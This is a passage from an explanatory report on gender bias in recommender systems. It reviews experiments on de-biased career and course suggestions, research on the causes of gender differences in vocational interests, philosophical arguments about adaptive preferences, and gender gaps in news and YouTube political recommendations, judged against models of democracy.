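Preferences may still matter, since almost nine in ten applicants for the formerly "men's" jobs were men even after the change. The data also stop when an employer contacts an applicant, so they don't show who got the job. A label in an advert also differs from a place in a ranked list, though people are probably at least as unlikely to apply for a job they never see as for one marked for the other sex.

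The change mostly opened up lower-paid jobs and did little for the most segregated ones. In job titles where men had made up more than 80% of the people previously contacted, women's share rose by less than two percentage points, which could be due to chance. Drivers, electricians and nurses were among the occupations that hardly changed. A woman without an electrician's certificate can't respond to a more welcoming advert for electricians, so for jobs like these, the courses and careers she came across years earlier matter more.

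## Course and career suggestions that fit gender stereotypes

Colleges, careers services and adult education providers can use recommenders to suggest courses and careers. The software learns from earlier students, most of whom made choices typical of their gender. *De-biasing* means changing the data, model or ranked list to reduce a group difference. Here it would show women more engineering and men more nursing. In two experiments, the average participant preferred the suggestions without de-biasing.

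### Students and college majors

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations*, built a system that recommends college majors. They trained it on the declared fields of study of 16,619 Facebook users and on the books, films, hobbies and other things those users had liked. One model turned each person's likes into a list of numbers, and another predicted the field of study from those numbers.

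To de-bias the system, the researchers averaged the women's lists and the men's lists and took the direction from one average to the other, $v_B$, scaled to length one. They then removed from each person's list $p_u$ whatever pointed in that direction:

$$p_u' = p_u - (p_u \cdot v_B)\,v_B$$

The comparison system, called "gender-aware", learned only from people of the user's own gender. It suggested computer science and mechanical engineering only to men, while the de-biased system suggested computer science to women and men about equally often.

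Each of 202 students at an American university saw three suggestions from one of the systems. A suggestion scored 1 if the student would consider it as a career, 0.5 if the student didn't know and 0 if not. The gender-aware system's suggestions averaged 0.372 and the de-biased system's averaged 0.279, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025), in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, point out several flaws in the study by Wang and colleagues. The de-biased system had more data because it learned from both genders. It also lacked the terms that raise the scores of popular fields, because Wang and colleagues wanted to reduce popularity bias as well. Students may have rejected its suggestions because the fields were obscure. Wang and colleagues had checked the de-biasing by measuring the gap between women's and men's average predicted scores, which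 doesn't reliably reflect what people see. Dividing every score by ten cuts that gap by 90% but leaves every list in the same order.

Neither system was good at suggesting fields. On a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy for the top three suggestions, the de-biased system scored 0.0050 and the gender-aware one 0.0009. A random ordering of the 1,380 fields would score about 0.0015. The data were noisy because users typed in their own fields, and at least one entered a fictional subject. About 82% of the students had also already settled on a major, so they had little use for suggestions.

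Wang and colleagues suspect that students avoid careers they associate with the other gender. Suggestions averaged 0.36 when students thought their own gender dominated the career and 0.23 when they thought the other did. The journal version, *When Biased Humans Meet Debiased AI* (2023), reports that the gap came mainly from men, whose scores were 0.47 and 0.15, while women's scores hardly differed. The researchers suggest that better pay and status attract women to male-dominated careers. But the figures don't separate reluctance to work mostly with the other gender from dislike of the work itself, so a man who turns down nursing may simply not want to be a nurse.

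### A second experiment, with evening classes

Krause and colleagues repeated the comparison with two recommenders that shared the same basic design. The catalogue had 100 course titles modelled on those of a German adult education provider. The training data came from 284 people, 210 of them women, who each made 40 choices, each time from four random courses. Women more often picked languages, culture and sport (mostly yoga and Pilates), and men more often picked media, politics and soft skills such as leadership. Women chose a class on vegan Black Forest cherry cake 38% of the times they saw it, compared with 9% for men.

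The ordinary model is a form of matrix factorisation. Its score for a course combines the person's numbers, $u_i$, the course's numbers, $v_j$, and a constant for the course's general popularity, $c_j$. The researchers' de-biasing method, *gender deconfounding*, adds another constant for the person's gender during training:

$$\mu_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j + c_j + c_j^{\text{gender}(i)}$$

The added constant captures how much women, or men, like a course on average. The software sets only this constant to zero when it makes recommendations, so a person's own choices still count. Each gender needs its own constant because if only women had one, setting it to zero would give everyone men's average taste as a starting point.

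Before showing anyone the results, Krause and colleagues compared this method with two others, including the one from the earlier experiment. The rank gap in the table is the average difference between a course's position in women's rankings and in men's. Purity, which runs from −1 to 1, measures whether the courses that move down a group's ranking are the ones unusually popular with that group. It helps identify methods that close the gap by scrambling the list.

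| Method | Rank gap | Purity | Accuracy (NDCG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 3.80 | – | 0.73 |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Subtracting the gender's average | 1.82 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gender deconfounding | 1.43 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

For the main experiment, in April 2024, the researchers recruited German speakers online and obtained 762 valid responses, 378 from women and 384 from men. In a two-by-two design, participants got either the ordinary or the de-biased recommender, and either did or did not first read a short explanation of gender bias. The explanation ended with a statement that an algorithm had removed gender stereotypes from the recommendations. This was untrue for the half of its readers who got the ordinary recommender, which let the researchers separate the effect of the text from the effect of the recommendations.

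Each participant made ten choices, each among four courses from one half of the catalogue, and the software then ranked the courses in the other half. Both recommenders worked reasonably well. Participants sorted ten courses, five that the software had ranked high and five it had ranked low. On average, their top five included 3.6 to 3.8 of the courses the software had ranked high, compared with 2.5 for guessing.

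Participants then rated their top five recommendations on seven-point scales. On average, they rated the ordinary recommender higher, both for its quality and for the courses it suggested. Women accounted for this result. Men rated the de-biased version slightly higher, by a margin that could be chance. The difference between women and men was statistically significant ($p = 0.006$ for quality and $0.003$ for the courses) but small, explaining about 1% of the variation in ratings by the researchers' figures. The explanation of gender bias made no significant difference, although the groups that read it were at least as satisfied as those that didn't.

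### Why women's ratings fell

The simplest explanation is that the women liked yoga and languages better than the courses that replaced them. But women also supplied 74% of the training data, so Krause and colleagues can't tell whether gender or being in the majority produced the result.

The model's design suggests how majority status could matter. Suppose a cooking class is worth 2 points to the average woman and 0 to the average man. If three-quarters of the data comes from women, the ordinary model's single popularity constant for the class would be about 1.5. Gender deconfounding is meant to move the constant to the midpoint, 1, which is closer to men's average taste and further from women's. The correction could then make recommendations more accurate for men and less accurate for women. This can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers' inspection showed that de-biasing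 did give men more stereotypically female courses. Repeating the experiment with equal numbers of women and men in the training data would help test the explanation.

More speculatively, Krause and colleagues suggest that women feel less confident in unfamiliar settings. But the women in their experiment were more willing than the men to consider a career dominated by the other gender.

The ratings are limited evidence of what people want. Participants judged course titles without attending any classes. Some questions asked whether the courses matched the person's taste, which puts a method that deliberately gives less weight to typical tastes at a disadvantage. In real life, the preference for typical courses could be stronger, because an unusual choice affects how other people see you in a way that a survey answer doesn't. It could also be weaker if people came to enjoy courses they would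 never have picked.

The well-designed experiment concerned evening classes, where a stereotyped list does little harm, while the one about careers, where more is at stake, had serious flaws. So there is fair evidence that de-biasing slightly lowers women's satisfaction with leisure courses when most of the training data come from women, but not much evidence about how people would respond to de-biased career advice.

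### What women and men say interests them

Much larger surveys show that women and men differ on average in the work that interests them. *Men and things, women and people* (2009) combined results for about 503,000 people from the manuals of 47 questionnaires. Men leaned towards working with things and women towards working with people. Psychologists measure the size of such a gap as

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{men}} - M_{\text{women}}}{s}$$

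where $M$ is a group's average score and $s$ the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary. Here $d$ was 0.93, which counts as large. *Are gender differences in vocational interests universal* reports a similar gap of 1.04 across 42 countries, with much smaller gaps for ideas versus data (0.29) and for prestige (0.18).

Even a large gap leaves a lot of overlap. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a $d$ of 0.93 means that a randomly chosen man leans further towards things than a randomly chosen woman about 74% of the time. About 18% of women lean further towards things than the average man. A recommender that guessed from gender alone would misjudge many people.

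Interests also don't fully account for who does which job. *Interested and employed* (Hoff, Granillo-Velasquez and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 specific interests of 1.28 million Americans with employment in matching occupations. The correlation between the gender gaps in interest and in employment was 0.66, so the interest gaps account for a little under half of the variation in the employment gaps ($0.66^2 \approx 0.44$). Fewer women worked in many high-status jobs, and in jobs with tools and machinery, than their interests predicted, as did fewer men in jobs that help others.

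A careers recommender that learns from who holds which job will tend to show women fewer machinery jobs than their own interests warrant. For its designers, this error matters more than the size of the gap between men's and women's interests. Correcting it brings the suggestions closer to women's preferences.

### The dispute about causes

The main evidence for a biological contribution comes from girls with congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a genetic condition that exposes them to high levels of androgens, hormones such as testosterone, before birth. *Early androgen exposure and human gender development* reports that over a dozen studies found stronger preferences for boys' typical toys, playmates and activities among these girls. The condition isn't randomly assigned, so other causes are possible. *Sexual Orientation in Individuals With Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* lists several, including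 parents' reactions to a daughter whose genitals look masculine and the effects of living with a chronic illness. Boys with the condition take similar medicines and don't play in a more masculine way than other boys. This is evidence against the medicines as the cause, but it doesn't rule out parents' reactions. Findings about childhood play also don't directly show that androgens affect career choices.

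Gender gaps in career interests have changed too quickly for biology to explain, which is evidence of social causes. Bubany and Hansen (2011), in *Birth cohort change in the vocational interests*, compared American college students from 1976 to 2004. The gender gaps in scientific, business and clerical interests shrank, partly because women became more interested in business and men less interested in science. Stereotypes also seem to play a part. Master, Meltzoff and colleagues (2025) found that American schoolchildren hold quite different gender stereotypes about computing and engineering than about maths and science, and that this difference predicted how motivated they were to enter each field.

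The age at which gaps appear fits either account, because teenagers go through puberty and learn what others expect of them in the same years. In *Age and gender differences in Brazilian adolescents’ vocational interests*, the gap in practical and mechanical interests grew from a $d$ of 0.21 in the fifth grade to 0.88 in the twelfth, as boys' interest rose and girls' fell.

*Sex differences in adolescents occupational desires are universal*, a commentary from the Institute for Family Studies, argues that if social factors cause gender gaps in career interests, the gaps should shrink as those factors weaken. *Gender Differences in Vocational Interests Across 57 Countries* (2025) tested this with data on about 109,000 people. In more equal countries, the gaps were larger for practical, scientific and social interests but smaller for artistic, business and clerical ones. Neither a simple biological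 theory nor a simple social one predicts this mix.

*A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox*, which covers 54 articles, found that some psychological differences between women and men grow with better living conditions and others shrink. Agneta Herlitz, one of its authors, told Karolinska Institutet (2024) that the researchers can't yet say whether equality affects these differences more than economic conditions do. More equal countries also tend to be richer, and people there may be freer to follow their interests or may face different stereotypes.

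Biology and society probably both contribute to the gender gap in interests, but nobody can say with confidence how much each contributes. An operator therefore can't separate the natural part of the gap, which recommendations could follow, from the social part they should correct.

### Adaptive preferences

*Sour Grapes* (1983), by the philosopher Jon Elster, is the best-known treatment of *adaptive preferences*, which are preferences formed under restricted options or unjust conditions. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of justice if a lack of options has shaped those wants. The fox's contentment without grapes doesn't show that keeping them out of reach did no harm.

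On this argument, women's ratings support a stereotyped course list only if they show what suits these women. If women have become less interested in engineering because it seemed closed to them, their ratings partly reflect that perceived barrier, so high satisfaction can't show that the list is fair.

Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) also considers people who, unlike Elster's fox, never learn to want more. One example is Jayamma, an Indian woman who carried bricks at a kiln for years while men moved on to better-paid work there, and who accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum thinks some adaptation is good, such as when children give up wishing to fly like birds. To tell harmful cases from harmless ones, Nussbaum uses a list of central capabilities, which are things every person should be able to do or be, including seeking work on an equal basis with others.

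Serene Khader gives a narrower definition in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person examined it and had better conditions. Khader warns against assuming that deprived people can't think for themselves, since many are making a sensible bargain among bad options. She argues that outsiders should talk to them to find out whether this is the case.

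By these standards, few of the preferences in the German experiment seem suspect. No one bars women from an evening class on politics, and a woman who picks yoga gives up nothing on Nussbaum's list. Khader's definition doesn't apply either, because yoga doesn't hinder flourishing. Elster's account could apply if years of discouragement shaped the choice, but ten clicks on course titles aren't enough evidence to tell whether they did.

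The argument is stronger for careers. A schoolgirl might dismiss engineering because she expects to be the only girl in the class, and change her mind if that expectation changed, much as women in Xiamen applied for "men's" jobs once the adverts stopped asking for men. The argument can also apply to men, although writers on adaptive preferences have mostly had women in mind. A boy who would make a good nurse but fears ridicule has adapted to a restriction. Even so, a preference for nursing over engineering is consistent with a good life, so Nussbaum and Khader would have little reason to call it defective. Nussbaum wants people to have real opportunities, whether or not they take them up, which is a reason to show the girl engineering without hiding nursing from her.

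### The case against discounting preferences

Many people would call it paternalistic to give women a list they like less for their own good. A related complaint in the Institute for Family Studies commentary is that explaining girls' interests by outside forces "robs girls and women of personal agency". The experiments lend these objections some support, because ignorance of the problem doesn't seem to explain participants' preferences. Half of the German participants had read why stereotyped suggestions might hold people back, and this didn't noticeably change their ratings. Most of the American students agreed that gender stereotypes in career choice are undesirable, yet on average they still preferred the gender-aware system's suggestions.

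Defenders of de-biasing can answer that any list of suggestions influences people's judgement. In *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), 71% of essays written with a biased chatbot recommended a stereotypical job for the person described, against 39% with a neutral one. Defenders can also point out that gender deconfounding keeps a woman's own choices in the calculation and removes only an average for her gender, which is hard to describe as overruling her. But this defence works only when the software has enough information about her. If it has only ten of her choices, data about similar people may be a helpful guide to her taste, and withholding that data makes the list worse for her.

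Another objection is that all preferences have social causes. A man may love physics because his mother taught it, and a belief in gender equality also comes from upbringing. If a social origin disqualified a preference, a recommender could not be guided by any preference, even the preference for de-biasing. Elster, Nussbaum and Khader avoid this problem by objecting only to certain origins or certain effects. Telling a girl that engineering isn't for girls reduces the range of careers she can imagine for herself, while a mother's enthusiasm for physics expands that range for her son.

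That distinction is sound in principle but hard for an operator to apply, because the theory gives no rule for deciding which of a user's preferences to discount. Two women may give a leadership course the same low rating, one because meetings bore her and the other because she has learned that people dislike ambitious women. Software can't tell these reasons apart from the rating alone. Discounting the rating for all women would treat the first woman as a victim, and would itself rest on a generalisation about women. Khader's remedy is a conversation, which a careers adviser can have with someone but which is much harder to provide through a ranked list.

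The adaptive preference argument is therefore a good reason not to treat high ratings as proof that a stereotyped list is harmless, but it does little to justify replacing what a particular person likes.

### Adding options without removing any

An operator can avoid much of this dispute by keeping the suggestions people prefer and adding some they wouldn't normally get. Suppose a woman would like 40% of the courses she is usually shown and 20% of less typical ones. On average, she would like four courses in a list of ten usual ones. Replacing two of them with less typical courses would lower that to 3.6, while adding the two to the end would raise it to 4.4 and make the list twelve courses long.

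Gender deconfounding could help to tailor the additions to each woman, because it separates a person's own choices from the average for their gender. The software could look for courses that suit her own choices but rank low once it takes the gender average into account. For example, it might show the leadership course to a woman who had picked classes on economics and debating, but not to one who had picked neither. Neither experiment tested such a mixed list, so its effect on satisfaction is unknown.

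In a follow-up survey, Wang and colleagues asked 20 of their students to rate, on a five-point scale, what would make them more likely to accept de-biased suggestions. Explaining the bias scored highest, at 4.20. Offering the field as a minor, a secondary subject alongside the current major, scored 4.10. Success stories about people of the student's own gender scored only 3.30, and one student objected that they make the under-represented group look like an anomaly. When Krause and colleagues tried a short explanation of the bias, it had no significant effect, so offering minors also needs a proper test, despite its high rating.

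*Gender differences in vocational interests decrease with age, study finds*, a research summary from the University of Illinois, covers 49 studies that followed people over time. Gender gaps in interests widened sharply in puberty and tended to narrow later, and the researchers suggest late adolescence as the best time to start recruiting women for male-dominated fields. Most of the American students had already chosen their subjects, but a school careers service reaches people before they choose. At that point, they can dismiss an unfamiliar suggestion in a few seconds, while a missing one can close off a profession. The service therefore has a stronger reason to add unfamiliar suggestions than a provider of yoga classes, whose customers can try something else next term.

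## News and political information

News recommendations affect more than the people who receive them, because readers vote and other people have to live under the governments they elect. *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (Helberger, 2019) describes two roles for the media in a democracy. They should tell citizens what they need to know to choose politicians and hold them to account, and they should provide a forum where people meet opinions unlike their own. If a recommender shows women less political news than men, women may be less able to defend their interests at elections, even if they all like their recommendations.

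That worry applies to politics far more than to sport. Tomasik (2025), in *More Americans get news about government and politics than about other topics*, describes a survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Among people who voted in the 2024 presidential election, 70% often got political news, compared with 45% of eligible people who didn't vote. In both groups, 27% often got sports news. This doesn't show that political news makes people vote, since an interest in politics could lead to both. But missing sports news doesn't make anyone a less effective citizen, so a gap in sport recommendations is closer to a gap in film recommendations.

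### What women and men follow

Women and men differ in the news they follow, and interest in politics doesn't fully explain the difference. YouGov found that among readers of printed newspapers, 67% of women and 59% of men usually read the domestic news. Women were also more likely to read European news (48% against 36%) and fashion (47% against 32%), while men were more likely to read the sports pages (59% against 45%). People who still read a printed paper aren't typical, however. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, found that among 18- to 24-year-olds, men were relatively more interested in science and technology and women in mental health.

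Older US surveys fit the stereotype better. Pew Research Center's *Where Men and Women Differ in Following the News* (2008) describes men as more interested in international affairs, Washington politics and sport, and women as more interested in weather, health, natural disasters and tabloid stories. Pew found that men made up 74% of the sports news audience in 2006.

The evidence on interest in news as a whole is harder to interpret. In Australia in 2024, 47% of Gen Z men but only 23% of Gen Z women said they were very interested in news, according to Missing Perspectives' *New report finds growing distrust in news*. A year later, Mumbrella's *Gender news gap widens, Australia warms to AI news* reported that women were increasingly moving away from news. Yet Women's Agenda's *Women are returning to the News. It's time the News reflected them*, an opinion article from 2026, says that 43%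 of Australian women have a high interest in news and that this share has been climbing since 2023. The gap could widen even as women's interest rises if men's interest rises faster, but women can't have been both moving away from news and returning to it unless the two articles rely on different measures.

Women's Agenda blames news coverage for much of women's lack of interest in news. Women make up 26% of the people shown, quoted or discussed in news media worldwide, and an analysis of over 200,000 Australian articles found that reporters quoted men more than twice as often as women. In 1978, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman and colleagues called such treatment "symbolic annihilation", meaning that the media omit, trivialise or condemn women. Reuters Institute's *People are turning away from the news* adds that young women often feel the media represent them unfairly, and that interest is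 higher in groups the news caters to, such as wealthier, older white men.

This could explain a lasting gap, but not recent changes. Women's Agenda concedes that decades of pledges have barely altered women's share of coverage. If so, coverage alone can't explain why Australian women's interest fell for years and then recovered. Some of the imbalance among the people quoted also reflects who holds office, which editors don't control. Researchers could separate taste from coverage by showing people the same story with different people quoted, which a survey of interests doesn't do.

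A recommender that learns from clicks can't distinguish a group's interest in a topic from its response to how the topic is covered. It also can't commission an article on pensions that quotes women, but it could rank such an article higher if an editor had published one.

### Bots with hobbies

Software now chooses much of the news people see. Across 48 markets, 54% of people get news from social media and video platforms and 51% from news organisations' own sites and apps, according to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). YouTube alone is a news source for 34%.

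In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether someone's hobbies affect the political content YouTube recommends. They ran 160 bots, programs that operate accounts much as a viewer would. Half were "male-coded" and watched videos about cars, sport and gaming. The "female-coded" half watched how-to and style videos and personal blogs. The researchers chose these categories using earlier data on what women and men watch on YouTube.

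Each bot began with ten selected videos, eight from its hobby categories and two from News & Politics. It then took 150 steps through YouTube's recommendations, clicking on hobby videos 80% of the time and political ones 20%. Because all the bots clicked on political videos at the same rate, any difference in the political videos recommended to them is a conditional gap, meaning one that remains when political viewing is held fixed.

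The bots collected 509,336 recommendations, of which 78,728 were political. A language model, GPT-5 mini, sorted the political videos into 21 issues and labeled them as leaning left, right or neither. The researchers coded a tenth of these videos by hand, and their labels matched the model's 89% of the time for issue and 93% of the time for leaning.

Tan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bias. *Allocative bias* is a difference in how much political content each group gets or what that content is about. It is broader than allocative harm because it doesn't require anyone to have lost an opportunity. *Structural bias* concerns how the videos are spread within a group, such as whether its members mostly see the same ones or split into clusters. The table shows the allocative results for the last 50 steps.

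| | Male-coded | Female-coded |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, as a share of all recommendations | 13.4% | 17.2% |
| *As a share of political recommendations:* | | |
| Law and crime | 17.8% | 9.4% |
| Defence | 24.5% | 17.3% |
| International affairs | 11.4% | 15.1% |
| Culture and arts | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| Environment | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Neither left nor right | 63.3% | 70.9% |
| Left-leaning | 22.9% | 18.0% |
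| Right-leaning | 11.5% | 12.5% |

The female-coded accounts received more political videos, the opposite of what the stereotype would suggest. The groups differed significantly on eight of the 21 issues, when about one would be expected by chance. They also differed significantly in how many neutral videos they received, but the differences in left-leaning and right-leaning videos could be due to chance.

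Tan and colleagues conclude that YouTube steered male-coded accounts towards a narrow set of confrontational issues. However, these accounts saw only a little more about crime and defence than female-coded ones, and the larger difference is that they saw much less about other political issues. Multiplying the shares gives roughly 5.7 recommendations about crime and defence out of every 100 of any kind for male-coded accounts, and 4.6 for female-coded ones. For all other political issues, the figures are 7.7 and 12.6.

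To look for structural bias, the researchers linked two accounts if YouTube had shown both of them more than 20 of the same political videos. They then calculated each group's density, the share of possible links that existed:

$$D = \frac{2E}{N(N-1)}$$

where $N$ is the number of accounts and $E$ the number of links. Density was 0.29 for the male-coded group and 0.20 for the female-coded group, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Male-coded accounts therefore had more political videos in common. Female-coded accounts split more clearly into clusters, but that difference wasn't quite significant. An account's later recommendations also resembled what others in its cluster had clicked on. Some of that resemblance is unsurprising, because the researchers had formed the clusters from accounts with similar recommendations.

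### How the gap might arise

Tan and colleagues also simulated a recommender based on collaborative filtering. Each simulated user has a gender label and starts with random levels of interest in 21 issues, so the two groups don't differ at first. The system scores how similar users $i$ and $j$ are:

$$S_{ij} = \cos(x_i, x_j) + \beta\,\delta(g_i, g_j)$$

The first term compares the two users' interests, and the second adds a bonus, $\beta$, if they have the same gender label. The chance that user $i$ receives content from user $j$ is proportional to $e^{S_{ij}/\tau}$, so a lower $\tau$ favors the most similar users more strongly. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.05$, for example, a user is about seven times as likely to get content from someone of the same gender as from someone of the other gender with equally similar interests. With $\tau = 0.5$, the ratio is only 1.2.

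Recommendations then strengthen the interests they match. Over 150 rounds, the groups diverge, and the resulting differences between issues resemble those on YouTube.

This shows that a small bonus for gender can build up into a visible gap, and that more randomness in the recommendations would slow the process. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that YouTube gives such a bonus. The equations also treat all 21 issues alike, so they can't explain why crime videos went to the male-coded accounts in particular. A simpler explanation is that people who watch videos about cars and games also tend to watch videos about crime and defence, and YouTube's recommender has learned this.

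### What the bots can't show

Because the bots followed a script, the researchers could hold interest in politics constant, which is hardly possible with real people. But the experiment compares hobbies rather than women and men. A woman who watches gaming videos would presumably be shown much the same political content as a male-coded bot. The male-coded bots also had three hobby categories and the female-coded bots two, which may have affected how much room their feeds had left for politics. Any two sets of hobbies might produce as large a gap, and without a comparison between, say, gaming fans and car fans, it isn't clear that this one has much to do with gender.

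Real users don't devote exactly a fifth of their clicks to politics. If women click on political videos less than men do, the gap in how much politics they see could be the reverse of the gap among the bots. Real users also subscribe to channels, follow links from friends, and choose one political video over another because they care about the subject. The experiment is good evidence that someone's hobbies affect the politics YouTube recommends, but we can't use it to estimate how much political news women miss.

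### Taking gender out of the news

To close such gaps, an operator could remove information about gender from the recommender. In *FairRec*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) developed an early method for doing this with news. They were concerned about readers who like both fashion and basketball but get recommendations only for the one typical of their gender.

Adversarial de-biasing, which Bied and colleagues used for French job recommendations, trains a recommender to keep a second network from detecting gender. Wu and colleagues thought this left in too much information about gender, because gender helps predict clicks and the recommender therefore tends to keep it. So they represented each reader with two lists of numbers. $u^b$ is meant to capture everything that reveals gender, and $u^d$ the reader's remaining interests. The system uses the sum of the two to predict clicks during training,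 but only $u^d$ to rank articles.

The training objective has four parts:

$$\text{Loss} = E_{\text{click}} + w_1 E_b - w_2 E_d + w_3\,\text{Overlap}$$

$E_{\text{click}}$ is the error in predicting clicks. $E_b$ is the error in predicting gender from $u^b$. Training reduces this error so that gender information collects in $u^b$. $E_d$ is an adversary's error in predicting gender from $u^d$, and the recommender is trained to increase it. Overlap measures how far the two lists point in the same direction, and penalising it helps to keep gender information out of $u^d$. The $w$s are weights.

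The data covered a month of clicks by 10,000 readers, 4,228 of whom had given their gender. With an ordinary recommender, a classifier could guess a reader's gender from the top ten articles 70.1% of the time. Ordinary adversarial training reduced this only to 66.7%, while FairRec reduced it to 53.4%, close to the 50% for random lists. FairRec also slightly reduced AUC, the chance that the system ranks an article the reader clicked on above one they didn't, from 62.9% to 62.0%. Since guessing would score 50%, FairRec lost about 7% of the recommender's advantage over guessing.

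But this is a strict form of statistical parity, and it counts any sign of gender as unfair, even when it comes from a reader's own interests. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a woman had read about a former baseball player with brain cancer, the search for an Oscars host, and Miss Universe winners. FairRec raised the score of an article about which players an American football team might drop to save money from 0.20 to 0.75. The researchers see this as serving her interest in sport. It may, but reading about a former player's illness is weak evidence that she is interested in football payrolls. The test also doesn't measure whether readers get the news they need as citizens, so a site that showed everyone the same ten celebrity stories would pass.

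Later methods are more flexible. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026), which covers recommenders in general, also uses adversaries but lets the operator adjust, after training, how strongly to enforce parity. Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, tried asking language models to be fair. They gave three small models ten articles a person had read and asked for five more, changing only whether the prompt called the person "this user", "him", "her" or "them".

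A general instruction to reflect on possible bias roughly halved the differences between one model's recommendations for different pronouns. However, the match between that model's (Llama 3.1's) suggestions and the kinds of article people had clicked on also fell, from 0.61 to about 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match. An instruction that named gender as the bias to avoid could backfire. With "her" in the prompt, the models recommended more stories about women's achievements and women's sport, while the lists for "him" and "them" hardly changed. All three models date from 2024 or earlier and are far weaker than current ones, which may respond differently.

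### One gap, three verdicts

A news site might recommend articles in line with what each group clicks on, so that politics makes up 30% of the recommendations for men and 10% of those for women. Helberger argues that whether such a recommender is good for democracy depends on what one expects of citizens, and describes three main models of democracy.

In the liberal model, citizens mostly need to know enough to vote and to hear about crises. Otherwise they may read what they like. A liberal could therefore accept the gap if women still got the main election news, could change their settings, and their clicks reflected what they wanted. A site that showed a woman less politics merely because she was a woman would fail this standard, since the choice would no longer be hers.

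The participatory model sets a higher standard for citizens, who should know the issues in some depth and take an active part in politics. The media should mobilise every group in society. On this view, the gap is a failure even if the women are happy with it. Helberger suggests that a participatory recommender could nudge someone who spends much time on sport or celebrities to try some political news.

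In the deliberative model, citizens should meet views that challenge their own and argue about them in a common forum. Raising women's share of politics to 30% wouldn't be enough if women and men then read about entirely different political questions. A smaller share might do less damage if it covered the stories that everyone else was discussing. (Helberger also mentions critical theories, which would give more prominence to marginalised voices. Their supporters would want to know how many of the political stories quoted women.)

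The YouTube results also look different under each of the three models. By participatory standards, the female-coded accounts did better because they were recommended more politics and a wider range of issues. Someone applying the liberal model might object that YouTube was assuming preferences no one had expressed, since every bot requested the same amount of politics and none requested crime over culture. Someone with deliberative aims would like the number of videos the male-coded accounts had in common, but would dislike that political issues overlapped less between the two groups than within each.

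*Algorithmic News Diversity and Democratic Theory* argues that this debate relies on too few theories and neglects agonism, which treats conflict as a permanent part of politics rather than something for rational discussion to settle. From an agonistic view, the more neutral videos shown to the female-coded accounts aren't obviously better, because they could leave women with less practice in political argument.

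### Measuring diversity

An operator needs metrics to build any of this into software, and *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposes five. *Calibration* compares a list with the reader's own tastes, much as Steck did for films. *Fragmentation* measures how much readers' lists differ from one another. *Representation* measures how far the mix of viewpoints in a list differs from the mix in the available articles. *Activation* measures how emotionally stirring the articles are, and *alternative voices* measures how much attention minority perspectives get.

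A later framework, RADio, puts the five on a common scale and can give more weight to articles near the top of the list, as *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) explains. Each metric becomes a divergence between two distributions, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they have nothing in common. One measure with these properties is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

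$$JS(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

where $M$ is the average of $P$ and $Q$.

Suppose 30% of a site's articles are about politics, and a woman's reading history is 10% politics. For simplicity, this example sorts articles only into politics and everything else, and uses that split for both calibration and representation, where 0 is a perfect score. A list with 10% politics scores 0 on calibration and about 0.05 on representation, and a list with 30% politics scores the reverse. A liberal operator would choose the first list and a participatory operator the second.

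*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) warns that no score is good or bad in itself. Even a representation score of 0, which means the list matches the site, may be the wrong target. If a site mentions one party twice as often as another, a matching list repeats the imbalance. That may suit the participatory model, in which views should get space in proportion to their support, if the party has twice the support. It doesn't suit the deliberative model, in which views should get equal space. *D-RDW* (2025) aimed for large divergences because the articles in its dataset didn't mention parties equally.

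None of the five metrics directly measures a gender gap. On the imaginary site, every list could score 0 on calibration even if the average share of politics differed by 20 percentage points between women's and men's lists. An operator who wants to check for a gap has to calculate the scores separately for women and men and compare the content of their lists.

### Who decides what citizens ought to read?

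Many people would object that neither editors nor platforms should make this decision. Helberger cites the political scientist Jesper Strömbäck's view that asking everyone to keep up with the news demands too much, and accepts that newsrooms judge imperfectly what people need to know. A woman who ignores politics on one site may follow it closely on the radio. If the site pushes political stories at her because women on average read fewer of them, it treats her as a deficient citizen. A platform the size of YouTube would also have more influence over public opinion than any newspaper editor if it promoted the political content it considered valuable.

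The usual reply is that somebody has to select the news because no one can read everything, and that ranking by clicks is also a choice about what people see, often made to serve advertising. Helberger adds that it is hard to tell when nudging stops being education and becomes manipulation, and that outlets should explain their choices so the public can hold them to account.

This argument is a good answer to anyone who thinks that following clicks is neutral, but it doesn't justify every kind of selection. Anyone can buy a newspaper, see what its editors put on the front page and compare it with a rival's. Readers can't see what software has shown to other people, so a private nudge is harder to criticise than a front page. User control helps. *Overhead-free User-side Recommender Systems* (2024) describes software that lets readers set the mix themselves, for instance equal numbers of Republican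 and Democratic articles. European law also gives users of the largest platforms a right to a feed without profiling. But people who don't care about politics are unlikely to change their settings to get more of it.

Helberger mentions the option of putting essential information on the general pages and using recommendations only as an extra. This would avoid most of the objection. Women and men would see the same few stories about an election or a crisis at the top of the page, and could still get different amounts of sport and fashion below. Nobody would have to guess who needed educating. Someone would still have to pick the stories, and a public broadcaster has a better claim to do that than a video platform funded by advertising, because it has a duty to serve the whole population and answers to it.

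## Recommendations from chatbots that know only a name or a gender

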